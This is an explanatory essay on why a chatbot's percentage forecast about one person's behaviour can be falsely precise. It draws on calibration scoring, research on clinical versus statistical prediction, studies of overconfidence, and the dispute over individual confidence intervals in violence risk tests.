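# False precision when language models forecast how a particular person will behave

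## What a percentage about one person claims and how it can be checked

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can put a probability on almost any event a user describes, including what another person will do. When users ask how a partner will take some news or whether a friend will lend them money, the reply may contain a percentage. It looks like the chance of rain in a weather report, but a weather service can check its 70% forecasts against years of rainfall records, while the chatbot's user usually has one person, one question and a few paragraphs of description.

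Suppose a user wants to work four days a week. She tells a model that her manager has run the team for six years, lets people work from home on Fridays, and dislikes surprises. She asks whether he will agree, and the model answers "73%".

At the least, the number means that of all the events to which the model gives 73%, about 73 in every 100 should happen. Philosophers have long disputed whether there is also a correct probability for this one manager, but this modest reading does not depend on the answer. It does require a clear definition of what counts as agreeing and by when. Without one, nobody can mark the forecast right or wrong if he offers a three-month trial or says yes next year.

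### How the number can fail

The model's percentages may be wrong on average. If it gives each manager in a group a 73% chance of saying yes and only half of them do, its percentages are poorly calibrated, meaning that they do not match the observed frequencies.

A model's forecasts may also be right on average and still be useless. A model that gives roughly the same percentage for every manager, flexible or stubborn, has poor discrimination, meaning that its forecasts do not separate cases where the event happens from cases where it does not.

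False precision means stating a number more finely, or further from the base rate, than the evidence supports. The base rate is how often the outcome occurs among comparable people. Suppose that 60% of comparable managers agree to a request about working hours, and that nothing in the user's description of the manager is relevant to that request. The evidence then supports an estimate near 60%. An answer of 73% is about 13 points too high, and rounding it to 75% would not fix that. If the description does justify a higher estimate, but only "somewhere between 65% and 80%", then 73% is within the supported range but more exact than the evidence allows.

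*Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), a paper on how language models express doubt, notes that speakers can usually round 52 to 50 without misleading anyone, but saying "52" when the figure is 50 can mislead, because a number that is not round implies exactness. It adds that figures from machines in particular can imply unwarranted precision.

### Scoring ten forecasts

Calibration and discrimination both have standard measures. The oldest in common use comes from the US Weather Bureau, where Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted a score that forecasters could not improve by writing down something other than what they believed. In its modern form the Brier score is the average squared gap between the stated probability *p* and the outcome *y*, where *y* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

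Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Lower is better. Imagine ten users with ten managers. The model writes 90% for five of them and 30% for the other five.

| Stated probability | Managers | Agreed | Refused | Sum of squared gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 | 4 | 1 | 4 × 0.01 + 1 × 0.81 = 0.85 |
| 30% | 5 | 2 | 3 | 2 × 0.49 + 3 × 0.09 = 1.25 |

The gaps add up to 2.10, and dividing by ten gives a Brier score of 0.21.

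Expected calibration error ignores single outcomes and compares groups. It sorts the forecasts into groups of similar stated probability, takes the distance in each group between the average stated probability and the share of events that happened, and averages those distances, weighting each group by its size:

Expected calibration error = Σ (nₘ/N) × |share that happened in group m − average stated probability in group m|

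Four of the five managers given a 90% chance of agreeing did agree, which is 80%, so that group is off by 0.10. Two of the five given a 30% chance agreed, which is 40%, so that group is also off by 0.10. The expected calibration error is therefore 0.10.

A rule that forecasts 60% for every manager has a calibration error of exactly zero, because six of the ten agreed and 60% is therefore the base rate in this set. Its Brier score is (6 × 0.16 + 4 × 0.36)/10 = 0.24, which is worse than the model's. A third measure, AUROC, isolates discrimination. It is the share of all pairs of one manager who agreed and one who refused in which the one who agreed had the higher forecast, with ties counted as half.

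| Forecaster | Expected calibration error | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model (90% or 30%) | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.71 |
| Always the base rate (60%) | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.50 |

So the perfectly calibrated forecaster is the one that tells nobody apart. Its AUROC of 0.50 is a coin toss. (Ten cases are far too few to establish any of this about a real model. One more refusal in the top group would double that group's error or worse.)

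The Brier score reflects the difference because it depends on both properties. In *The Brier score and its decomposition*, Kolassa writes the score as uncertainty plus reliability minus resolution. Uncertainty depends only on the base rate. Reliability is the penalty for stated probabilities that differ from the observed shares, and resolution is the credit for groups whose outcomes differ from the average. The model scores 0.24 + 0.01 − 0.04 = 0.21, and the base-rate rule scores 0.24 + 0 − 0 = 0.24.

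Brier warned that a good match between forecast and observed probabilities does not suffice to show that the forecasts are useful. He scored ten real rain forecasts at 0.19, against 0.42 for always forecasting a 30% chance of rain, which was the observed frequency. (He added up the gaps for "rain" and "no rain", so his scores are twice the modern ones.) *Calibration Is Not Enough* (Xia, Ulmer and colleagues, 2026) made the same point about language models with a simulation of 100,000 questions. An estimator that always output the overall average had a calibration error of 0.00, but a Brier score of 0.25 and an AUROC of 0.50.

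A language model can achieve low calibration error by keeping its stated confidence near the base rate, even though this does little to separate likely outcomes from unlikely ones. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) compared the confidence that models expressed in words with the agreement among ten sampled answers, on 842 factual and mathematical questions. Once converted to probabilities, the verbal confidence had about half the calibration error (0.037 against 0.070). But it clustered near the base rate of correct answers, so it also had half the resolution and a worse Brier score (0.171 against 0.147). These were small models answering quiz questions, so the sizes of the gaps may not carry over to a current chatbot forecasting a manager's behaviour. The same problem can still occur there, because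 calibration error and resolution are separate terms in the Brier score.

Neither measure is good at detecting a spurious last digit. If 70% of some set of managers agree and the model writes 73% for each of them, its expected Brier score rises from 0.21 by the square of the gap, 0.03² = 0.0009, which is hardly noticeable. Writing 90% instead would add 0.04, which a decent test could detect.

### What the last digit would cost to check

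How much data would it take to tell 73% from 70%? Someone would have to collect comparable cases, count how many ended in agreement, and hope that the margin of error came out smaller than the three-point gap. The usual formula for the number of cases is

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

Here 1.96 is the number of standard errors that gives 95% confidence, p(1 − p) is the variance of a yes-or-no outcome (0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21), and d is the gap, 0.03. The result is 896, or roughly 900 managers. By the same formula, telling 73% from 72% takes about 7,600 cases. Coarser claims need far fewer, about 320 for a five-point gap and 80 for a ten-point gap. With 900 cases, however, a real three-point difference would be statistically significant only about half the time, and raising that chance to 80% takes about 1,800.

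The user will learn from her manager's answer whether she gets her Fridays off, but one answer is almost no evidence of whether 73% was a better forecast than 70%. If he agrees, the outcome favours 73% by a ratio of 73 to 70, or about 1.04. If he refuses, it favours 70% by 30 to 27, or about 1.11.

A company with many millions of users could in principle collect 900 outcomes. It would first have to decide which managers count as comparable. This is the reference class problem, which has no agreed solution. A good result would be evidence that the model's 73% forecasts are reliable as a group, but it would not show how well this description of this man supports a 73% forecast.

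Scientists conventionally choose how many digits to report based on an estimate's uncertainty. Huang, Diggans and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, round each estimate so that its last digit is no finer than its margin of error. A chatbot's "73%" normally comes without a margin of error, so readers can't round it this way.

Part of the check doesn't require outcomes, because anyone can ask the model the same question again and see whether the answer changes. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) reports that averaging ten independent runs of one forecaster, GPT-5.1 with web search, on the same questions lowered the Brier score from 0.152 to 0.142. Averaging would have changed nothing if the runs had agreed. If the runs differ only by random noise, an improvement of that size implies that a single run typically lands about ten points from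 the model's own average, so a forecast of 73% could easily have been 63% or 83%. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on another forecasting system, describes the same variability and also averages ten forecasts per question.

Models give steadier answers on some other tasks. In *CFOs Meet LLMs* (2026), a model forecast each of 6,075 survey responses three times from identical input, and differences between responses accounted for about 96% of the variance in its forecasts. Repeats of the same forecast still had a standard deviation about a fifth of the overall one, which would be 4 points if the overall figure were 20. A model can also write 73% every time it reads the same paragraphs and still be wrong.

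A percentage can also be tested for consistency with the model's answers to related questions. If those answers contradict one another, someone can place a set of bets against them, called a Dutch book, that guarantees a profit. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) applied this test to stock forecasts from the open model GPT-OSS-120B, which gave four decimal places because the prompt asked for them. Rounding to four places could produce a guaranteed profit of at most 0.00005 per unit staked. The average profit was 0.0021, about forty times more, so the model's answers contradicted one another by more than rounding could explain.

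### Three ways to get a probability from a model

A language model produces text in small pieces called tokens, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Researchers can therefore look for a forecast in three places.

People can ask a language model for a percentage and read it in the answer. This percentage is the stated probability. The model generates the digits of "73%" as tokens, the same way it generates the rest of the sentence.

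Researchers can ask a model for a plain yes or no and read the token probability, which is the probability the model assigns to "Yes" as its next token. If "Yes" has a probability of 0.66 and "No" has 0.22, rescaling the two to add up to one gives 75% for "Yes".

Another way to get a percentage is to ask the model the same question many times, with some randomness in how it chooses tokens, and count the yes answers. If it answers yes in fifteen of twenty runs, the percentage is 75%.

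The three often disagree. In *Speak vs. Know*, Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026) asked three models to predict how particular groups answer the World Values Survey, an international opinion poll. On 37% of the questions, the answer with the highest stated percentage was not the one with the highest token probability. They explain that a list of percentages is text about the group, and nothing in the model ties that text to the probability of the token it would pick if it had to answer as a member. Token probabilities were also concentrated on one or two options, while stated percentages were more spread out and closer to the real distribution of opinion.

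The gap can also run the other way, with the written number as the more extreme one. On ten-option exam questions, *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) found mean stated confidence 25 to 60 points above mean token-probability confidence. (How overconfident models are when they forecast events is a matter for the calibration record.)

Token probabilities are not a gold standard either, because they depend on the preceding text. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) held each answer fixed and changed only the prompt before it, across five open models and four sets of questions. The average token score for the same answers was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced them. In 8 of the 20 combinations of model and question set, changing the prompt reversed whether the stated confidence or the token probability looked better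 calibrated.

Counting samples can exaggerate a model's confidence. With the randomness turned off, a model that gives "Yes" a token probability of 60% answers yes every time, so the count gives 100%. Ghosh and colleagues suspect a milder form of this in their data, where ten samples gave a coarse and often polarised score. Even so, sampling was the best method in their comparison for telling right answers from wrong ones, though it took about ten times as much computation.

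Stated probabilities change with the form of the request. When Ghosh and colleagues asked for confidence as a number from 0 to 100 and then as one of five verbal labels, the two rankings of the same answers barely correlated (0.13, where 1 would mean identical rankings). Models also tend to repeat a few numbers. Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026), in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, found that one model used only eight confidence values across a whole dataset and gave exactly 95% more than half the time. Earlier work cited in *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) found mostly multiples of five between 80% and 100%. An answer of 73% is not evidence that the model had more information, even though it looks more considered than a round number.

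The probabilities a model assigns to possible digits may contain information that the printed percentage leaves out. When the model writes the 7 in "73", it also assigns some probability to 6 and 8. Merdjanovska and colleagues averaged over these alternatives instead of using only the printed number. The number of distinct values per dataset rose from at most 12 to at least 630, and the scores became somewhat more useful for identifying which answers to reject.

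A chat window shows only text, so users rely on what the model writes, as Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) point out in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*. Even programmers with direct access to a model often cannot see its token probabilities. Liu and colleagues could still read them from GPT-4.1, but reasoning models do not support them, according to an error message quoted in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK 相容性*, a Chinese-language page for developers who connect to Claude through OpenAI's software, lists the field for token probabilities as always empty. Anyone can still sample the model's answers by starting twenty new chats about the same manager, but few people will, so users normally see only the forecast the model writes.

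### The probability that he agrees and the confidence that the answer is right

Much of the research on stated probabilities concerns a slightly different quantity from the one the user wants, which is the probability that her manager agrees. For example, *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) defines confidence as the model's estimate of the probability that its own answer is correct.

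The model's confidence in its answer equals the probability of the event when the question has exactly two outcomes and the model answers "yes". "He will agree, and I am 73% confident" then means a 73% chance that he will agree. If the model answers "no" with 73% confidence, the chance that he will agree is 27%. Readers can easily convert one figure into the other if they notice which one they were given.

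The conversion doesn't work when there are more than two outcomes. Suppose he might agree, refuse, or offer a trial, and the model predicts a trial with 45% confidence. If a trial is the most likely outcome, the probability that he agrees could be anywhere from 10% to 45%, with refusal making up the rest of the remaining 55%.

The distinction also affects scoring. Suppose a well-calibrated model gives half of the managers an 80% chance of agreeing and the rest a 20% chance. These forecasts separate the managers who agree from those who don't well. If the model instead reports confidence in its own answers ("yes" for the first half, "no" for the second), it reports 80% every time, which can't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. The Brier score is the same in both cases, but AUROC differs, so a published AUROC for confidence does not apply to forecasts about people.

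Neither quantity measures how well founded the 73% is. A model could base that figure on ten years of the manager's decisions or on a vague impression of managers in general, and the user would see the same number.

### What the model should write

There are three views on what the model should tell the user. The first is that it should give her its best number, 73%, because a definite figure can guide a decision and anyone can score it later. The second is that it should not give a percentage for a single person, because the evidence cannot support one and giving one would imply that it does. The third is that it should give a number in a form that shows how much evidence is behind it, such as "probably yes, between 55% and 85%, and mostly because managers in general tend to agree".

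## The case for giving a percentage

If the model gives no number, a user deciding whether to ask her manager for a four-day week will have to guess how the manager will respond. An estimate such as "73%" is therefore worth giving only if it is better than her own guess, but it doesn't have to meet the standards of a weather service.

Psychologists and sociologists have compared formulas with human judgement about individual people since the 1920s, and the formulas have done very well.

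### Formulas against experts

In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the American psychologist Paul Meehl asked how to use a file on a person to predict, for example, whether that person will reoffend on parole or do well at law school. Should an expert read the file and judge, or should a formula combine the facts in it?

Grove and Meehl later defined the two methods in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*. In clinical prediction, a person thinks the case over informally, sometimes with colleagues. Mechanical prediction uses a formal procedure, such as an equation, and is called actuarial when the rule comes from recorded outcomes. Meehl wanted both methods to have the same information, so that the comparison would test how they combined it.

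*The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) describes an early study in Illinois by the sociologist Ernest Burgess. He scored each prisoner 0 or 1 on 21 facts, including his age, his offence and whether he had ever held a job, and added up the scores. One of the 68 men with at least 16 points reoffended, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five.

Burgess then compared a cut-off of ten or more points with the opinions of two prison psychiatrists, using data on 1,000 men who had come before the parole board.

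| Forecaster | Correct when predicting success on parole | Correct when predicting a violation |
|---|---|---|
| First psychiatrist | 85% | 30% |
| Second psychiatrist | 80% | 51% |
| Burgess's points | 86% | 51% |

Predictions based on the points were about as accurate as each psychiatrist's on one kind of prediction and clearly more accurate on the other, even though the psychiatrists could call a man "uncertain" and the points had to classify everybody.

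Meehl's book covered about 20 such studies, and the experts did not outperform the formula in any of them. In 1966 Jack Sawyer extended the comparison to studies in which the expert also had information that the formula lacked, such as an interview, and still found no evidence that the experts predicted better. Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1989) reached the same conclusion from nearly a hundred comparisons. Two later meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, estimated the size of the difference.

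| Meta-analysis | Comparisons | Formula clearly better | About equal | Expert clearly better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grove and colleagues (2000) | 136 | 46% | 48% | 6% |
| Ægisdóttir and colleagues (2006) | 48 | 52% | 38% | 10% |

On average, the formulas were about 10% more accurate in the first and 13% more accurate in the second. Both averages are modest, and roughly half of Grove and colleagues' comparisons were ties, meaning the two hit rates differed by less than about nine or ten percentage points. (Recht gives the threshold as five.) In those comparisons, the expert did about as well as the formula, or at least not dramatically worse. In the other half, the formula won about eight times as often as the expert, and its wins tended to be bigger.

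A hospital or parole board that doesn't know which kind of case it faces should therefore choose the formula, because it would rarely lose much by doing so and formulas cost little to use.

Recht stresses how narrow Meehl's question was. There had to be few possible outcomes, the facts had to be recordable in a form that a formula could use, and the formula and the expert were to be judged on their average performance over many cases. "Will he agree to four days by the end of March?" meets the first condition. Meehl thought expert judgement indispensable for open questions such as "How should I bring it up with him?"

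### Why the formulas win

Dawes, Faust and Meehl attributed the result partly to consistency. A formula gives the same answer to the same facts every time, whereas a parole officer may weigh a prisoner's job history heavily one day and barely consider it another. Outcomes also shape the formula, while many experts never learn what happened to the people they assessed. Because the formula comes from outcomes, it already includes the base rate, which an expert has to remember, usually while reading the vivid details of a single case.

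Formulas seem to predict well largely because they are consistent, since their exact weights matter surprisingly little. Dawes and Corrigan (1974) found that formulas still predicted well with makeshift or even random weights, as long as each fact counted in the right direction.

A consistent score with the wrong weights can predict better than a judge who has the right weights but applies them inconsistently. Suppose two unrelated facts about a manager affect his decision, and one matters twice as much as the other. A score that counts them equally has a correlation of 3/√10, or about 0.95, with the ideal score, so the wrong weights reduce its predictive power by about 5%. Now suppose a judge has the weights exactly right, but her moods add random variation half as large as the real differences between managers. Her correlation with the ideal score is 1/√1.25, or about 0.89.

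Burgess's point system was an equal-weight formula of this kind, devised half a century earlier. Twenty-one yes-or-no facts can combine in more than two million ways, so almost no two prisoners would have matched exactly. Adding up the points gave only 22 possible totals, and many of those totals had enough men to count how many reoffended.

Recht offers a more radical explanation, which is that the contest was rigged from the start. Suppose that everyone with the same recorded facts must get the same forecast *p*, and that a share *q* of them turn out to agree. The average Brier score for that group is

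q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The forecaster cannot change the second term. The first is zero when *p* equals *q*, so the best forecast is the group's rate of agreement. Once everyone accepts that forecasts are judged by their average score, the ideal forecast is a statistic. Recht calls this "metrical determinism", meaning that the choice of score determines the best method.

The algebra is right, but it doesn't prove his claim that statistical rules win "almost by definition". It identifies the ideal forecast without showing who will come closest to it. A shrewd colleague of the manager might come closer than a formula based on forty old cases from another company. Recht himself lists ways a formula can go wrong: too few facts, useless facts, missing data, and a population that has changed since the outcomes were collected. The studies, not the algebra, show that formulas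 usually come closer anyway.

Some clinicians rejected the whole exercise on the grounds that every patient is unique. The epidemiologist Austin Bradford Hill replied in 1952 that if that were true, the clinical approach would fail too, because a doctor's preferred treatment also rests on what happened to earlier patients. Similarly, if the user thinks that her manager is like nobody else, she is still relying on how he and other people have behaved before.

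### The broken leg

Meehl saw one advantage for human judgement. Suppose a table of past behaviour shows that Professor Glotz goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays, but this Friday he has a broken leg. Anyone who knows this will put the chance near zero, while the table still gives 90% because it has no column for broken legs.

His response was to count how often people are right when they override a formula because they believe they have seen a broken leg. If the formula's yes-or-no predictions are correct nine times in ten, reversing them improves accuracy only in cases where the formula would be wrong more than half the time, which is more than five times its average error rate. An actual broken leg easily meets that standard, but "I just have a feeling about him" probably doesn't. Sawyer's result suggests that much of what experts pick up in interviews is more like that feeling than like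 a broken leg.

This exception matters a lot for questions about managers and partners. Suppose the user adds that her manager's boss told him last week to refuse all part-time requests. A formula with 21 inputs has none for that fact. A language model can take it into account even though nobody planned for it, which is probably the best reason to ask a model about a particular person when a formula exists. It is also a reason to distrust the model's number whenever the user knows something decisive and hasn't typed it in.

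### The user's own guess

The people in Meehl's studies were mostly professionals judging strangers. The user has worked for her manager for years, so it seems reasonable to expect her to predict the manager's behavior better than a psychiatrist working from a file would.

In five studies reported in *The overconfidence effect in social prediction*, Dunning, Griffin and colleagues (1990) asked participants to predict which of two responses a specific person would give, and to estimate how likely they were to be right. The predictions covered hypothetical dilemmas, staged situations in the laboratory and reports of everyday behaviour. Some participants had interviewed the person beforehand, and some were predicting their own roommates. In every version, participants were right much less often than they expected.

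The fifth study checked whether people meant their percentages by letting them bet either on their prediction or on a simple game of chance. The bets were evidence that the percentages reflected what people believed.

In a companion paper from the same year, Vallone and colleagues asked people to predict their own behaviour as well as other people's. The textbook *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making* puts the overconfidence across the two papers' more than 10,000 predictions at roughly 10 to 15 percent. At that rate, someone whose confidence averages 80% is right about 65% to 70% of the time.

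Dunning and colleagues found that people were generally most overconfident when they were most confident and when their predictions went against the base rate. Both conditions apply to a user who is certain that her manager will refuse a request that most managers grant.

Couples are no better at judging how accurately they know each other. Swann and Gill (1997), in *Confidence and Accuracy in Person Perception*, asked one member of each of 57 dating couples to fill in questionnaires as their partner would. These participants then estimated how many of their answers exactly matched their partner's.

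| Questionnaire | Items | Matches they expected | Actual matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enjoyment of various activities | 37 | 21.8 | 10.8 |
| Self-esteem | 20 | 13.1 | 8.7 |
| View of own abilities and looks | 15 | 7.8 | 4.5 |
| Sexual history | 10 | 6.1 | 3.6 |

(For the last row, Swann and Gill left out 11 couples who were not sexually active.) Requiring an exact match is a strict test, because an answer one step away on the scale counted as a miss. But the participants knew what they were estimating, and they still expected twice as many matches on the activities as they got.

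Confidence was also nearly unrelated to accuracy on three of the four questionnaires, where the correlation within couples was between −0.09 and 0.17. On the self-esteem questionnaire, the correlation was 0.53.

Swann and Gill followed 40 college roommates who had been strangers when the term began. Over six weeks, their average confidence in their impressions of each other rose from 63% to 70%, but their accuracy did not improve significantly. Swann and Gill propose that people become surer of an impression as it gains detail, whether or not the details are relevant. For example, someone who learns that a partner gives to charity and goes to church may become surer that the partner has had few lovers, although those facts may have nothing to do with it.

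The user's knowledge still has value. The daters' predictions matched exactly on 29% of the activities, compared with 14% expected from guessing. They also knew something about their own partners. The correlation between predicted and actual answers on that questionnaire averaged 0.57 for real couples, against 0.28 when Swann and Gill paired people at random. Someone can achieve a correlation of 0.28 by knowing how students in general feel about activities such as cleaning their rooms.

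The evidence gives the user reason to doubt her confidence, but less reason to doubt her knowledge. If she is 95% sure that he will refuse, she should be less sure. The experiments don't show whether a model would do better, because they compared people's predictions with what happened, never with a model's predictions. The first view depends on how people compare with models, so evidence that people are overconfident is not enough to support it.

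### What rounding costs

If a model writes "he'll probably agree" instead of giving a percentage, nobody can score the forecast until someone decides which percentages count as "probably", and readers may decide differently from the writer. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the chance of success at about 30% but wrote "a fair chance" in their report, and President Kennedy took that to mean good odds.

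Many intelligence analysts have preferred words to percentages because they consider world politics too complicated for anything finer. One leading textbook includes the question of how a 6-in-10 chance differs from a 7-in-10 chance, "beyond greater conviction". If these analysts are right, the extra detail in a percentage is noise, and rounding it away should not make forecasts less accurate. Rounding could even make them more accurate if the detail leads people to make forecasts that are too extreme.

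Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, checked this with data from the Good Judgment Project, which took part in forecasting tournaments run by a US intelligence research agency. Between 2011 and 2015, 1,832 people made 888,328 forecasts on 380 questions, such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear bomb before a certain date. The researchers replaced the exact percentages with coarser ones that matched the ways analysts usually write: seven categories for the official list of probability phrases, three for low, moderate and high confidence, and two for verbs like "we assess", which mean little more than that something is likely.

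Rounding consistently made the forecasts less accurate, including rounding to the seven categories that intelligence analysts were told to use. The result held for different scoring rules, for long and short time horizons, and when the researchers accounted for extreme forecasts. It also held for a wide range of people, and their education, skill with numbers and thinking style mattered less than the researchers' critics would have expected.

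In principle, the accuracy lost to rounding depends on the number of categories. Suppose a perfectly calibrated forecaster makes forecasts spread evenly between 0% and 100%. Her Brier score is 1/6, or about 0.167. Rounding each forecast to the nearest midpoint of *n* equal categories raises the score by 1/(12n²), the average squared distance between a forecast and its midpoint.

| Categories | Brier score | Increase |
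|---|---|---|
| No rounding | 0.1667 | |
| 2 | 0.1875 | 12.5% |
| 3 | 0.1759 | 5.6% |
| 7 | 0.1684 | 1.0% |
| 20 | 0.1669 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 0.1667 | 0.005% |

Moving from two categories to seven recovers most of the accuracy lost to rounding, while moving from 20 to 100 recovers practically none. The same absolute loss matters more to a very good forecaster, because her score is lower to begin with. But even for her, the case for saying "about 75%" instead of "probably" is far stronger than the case for saying "73%" instead of "about 75%".

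Another caveat is that a chatbot's fine distinctions might not contain information, even though the tournament forecasters' did. Those forecasters made an average of almost 500 forecasts each on questions with clear outcomes, some worked in teams, and some had an hour's training in base rates and similar matters. Researchers could find out with the same test, by collecting a few thousand of a chatbot's forecasts about people, waiting for the outcomes, rounding the forecasts, and seeing whether the score gets worse.

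Averaging over ten runs improved the Brier score of the GPT-5.1 forecaster in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* by 0.010. For the ideal forecaster above, rounding every forecast into ten equal categories would worsen the score by 0.0008. By this rough comparison, a company that wanted better percentages would gain about twelve times as much from averaging repeated runs as from keeping the detail lost to that rounding.

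### Clinician or formula?

Supporters of giving a percentage would like to apply Meehl's results to language models, on the grounds that a model is a computer program and computer programs beat experts. Recht even writes that statistical prediction methods are what people now call AI.

A chatbot forecasting a manager's decision is hard to classify under Meehl's definitions. It is mechanical, because a computer carries out every step, but it isn't actuarial in the relevant sense, because nobody derived its rule from a record of managers' decisions. Like a clinician, it combines the facts in a way that neither it nor its developers can write down as a formula. The meta-analyses didn't test this kind of forecasting, and we can't assume that a chatbot matches the success rate of parole tables just because both run on computers.

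It makes more sense to take the reasons for the formulas' success one at a time.

A language model has only part of a formula's consistency. Burgess's points depended on whether a man had held a job, however the clerk phrased it. The model works from the user's wording, so "he dislikes surprises" and "he likes to plan ahead" may lead to different percentages for the same man. Even identical wording can produce different answers from one run to the next. Averaging over several runs and several phrasings would remove much of this variation and give the model something like a formula's consistency. But averaging can't remove an error that all the runs share, such as giving too much weight to his dislike of surprises.

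A chatbot mostly lacks feedback from outcomes. It learns from text, some of which describes managers and what they decided, but those descriptions aren't a representative sample of decisions. People probably write more about a boss who refused outrageously than about one who simply agreed. A developer could train a model on recorded outcomes, which would bring it much closer to an actuarial rule, but someone would have to collect those outcomes first. Even where records exist, a formula may be the better choice, because regression, the standard statistical method for fitting such formulas, has beaten a language model given the same records.

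The model's most plausible advantage over the user is its knowledge of base rates. She knows one manager well and perhaps four or five others, while the model was trained on surveys, articles and advice columns about thousands. People went badly wrong when they predicted against the base rate, so the model would be useful even if it only pulled her back towards it. This is a reason to give the base rate, but not to adjust it to 73%.

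In Meehl's comparisons, the expert and the formula also worked from the same file, which usually neither had written. Here, the user writes the description herself. If she has wrongly decided that her manager is rigid, she will describe a rigid manager, and the model has no other source to check her account against. Swann and Gill's couples show how a long, detailed description could mostly record an impression that feels solid. The model's forecast is then partly her own guess, expressed as a percentage.

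When an expert insisted that a case was different, or that he was surer this time, Meehl wanted to know how often the expert had been right when he said so before. The same demand applies fully to a model that writes 73%. It is the strongest argument for having the model give a number at all, because a developer who lets it say only "it depends on your manager" will never find out how well it predicts.

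Until someone has kept that score for questions like hers, it is sensible to treat a chatbot as a well-read clinician who has never met the manager. A test that would change this is fairly easy to run. Several hundred employees could write down their own forecasts before asking for a change in their hours, then describe their managers to a model and record its forecasts. A third set of forecasts could come from a crude sum of points in Burgess's style, with one point if the manager has agreed to such a request before, one if the team is fully staffed, and so on. A few months later, each set would have a Brier score. Meehl's evidence suggests that the points would do at least as well as the employees or the model.

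## The case against a percentage for one person

People who think a model should not give a percentage for a single manager can draw on a long dispute about violent offenders. Psychologists have built tests that turn facts about an offender into a percentage risk of further violence, and courts and hospitals use them to help decide whether to confine someone. In 2007, Stephen Hart, Christine Michie and David Cooke, who study violence risk assessment, argued that these percentages mean almost nothing for any one person.

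The calculation was wrong, as critics pointed out within months. But part of the objection is still valid, and it applies better to chatbots than it did to the tests.

### Jones and the 52%

Hart and his colleagues state the reasoning behind the tests as a syllogism. In a test's original samples, 52% of the people who scored in category Y went on to commit violence. Jones scores in category Y. Therefore, Jones's risk of committing violence is similar to that of people in category Y.

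They distinguished two kinds of error. Group error arises because the 52% comes from a sample, so the true rate among everyone who would score in category Y may be somewhat different. Individual error is the uncertainty about whether Jones himself will be violent, and they argued that it must be considerably larger. If 54% of 500 voters in a poll support candidate Smith, we can forecast with reasonable confidence that Smith will win, but we will often be wrong about how a randomly chosen voter will vote.

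They measured both errors for two popular tests. The Violence Risk Appraisal Guide (VRAG) has 12 items, and its figures come from 618 patients who had left a maximum-security psychiatric hospital in Ontario. Static-99 has ten items, and its figures for sexual violence come from 1,086 offenders and patients in Canada and the UK. For every score category, Hart and his colleagues calculated one 95% confidence interval for the group and another for a single member. These are five of the nine VRAG categories:

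| VRAG category | People | Reoffended | Interval for the group | Interval for one member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 0% | 0–26% | 0–79% |
| 3 | 101 | 12% | 7–20% | 0–84% |
| 5 | 116 | 35% | 27–44% | 3–91% |
| 7 | 74 | 55% | 44–66% | 7–96% |
| 9 | 9 | 100% | 70–100% | 21–100% |

The group intervals were on average about 20 percentage points wide for the VRAG and 13 for Static-99. The individual intervals averaged about 85 and 86 points, which is most of the scale. Hart and his colleagues called the results "virtually meaningless" for individuals. They advised professionals to be extremely cautious with such tests, and perhaps to avoid them.

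### One card from a known deck

Both sets of intervals come from a formula that the statistician Edwin Wilson published in 1927. If a share *p* of *n* people in a sample reoffended, the formula gives a 95% confidence interval for the true share, with *z* = 1.96:

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

The interval narrows as *n* grows. For the group intervals, Hart and his colleagues set *n* to the number of people in the category, as is standard. For the individual intervals, they kept the group's *p* but set *n* to 1.

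They explained the idea with a card game. Dealer deals Player one card from an ordinary deck, and Player wins unless it is a diamond, so his chance of winning is 75%. Over 10,000 deals the formula gives an interval of 74% to 76%, and over 100 deals it gives 66% to 82%. For a single deal, z²/2n is 1.92 and z²/4n² is 0.96, so the limits are

Lower: (0.75 + 1.92 − 1.96 × √(0.1875 + 0.96)) / 4.84 = 0.57 / 4.84 = 12%

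Upper: (0.75 + 1.92 + 1.96 × √(0.1875 + 0.96)) / 4.84 = 4.77 / 4.84 = 99%

Hart and his colleagues concluded from this that Player cannot be highly confident of winning or losing a given deal. That is true, but the interval is not the reason. In an ordinary deck, 39 of the 52 cards are not diamonds, so the chance of drawing a non-diamond is exactly 75%, and nobody at the table has reason to think it might be 12%.

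### Why the individual intervals fail

Mossman and Sellke (2007), in *Avoiding errors about ‘margins of error’*, objected that the formula is meaningless with a 1 in place of *n*, because each rate came from a sample of *n* people. Imrey and Dawid (2015) give the longest rebuttal, in *A Commentary on Statistical Assessment of Violence Recidivism Risk*. They point out that the reoffending rate in a sample of one can only be 0% or 100%, since a rate of 13% would require 0.13 of a person to commit a crime.

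The substitution also discards information about how many people were observed. If 13% of a category reoffended, the interval for an individual is 0% to 84%, whether the category contained 107 offenders or 100,000.

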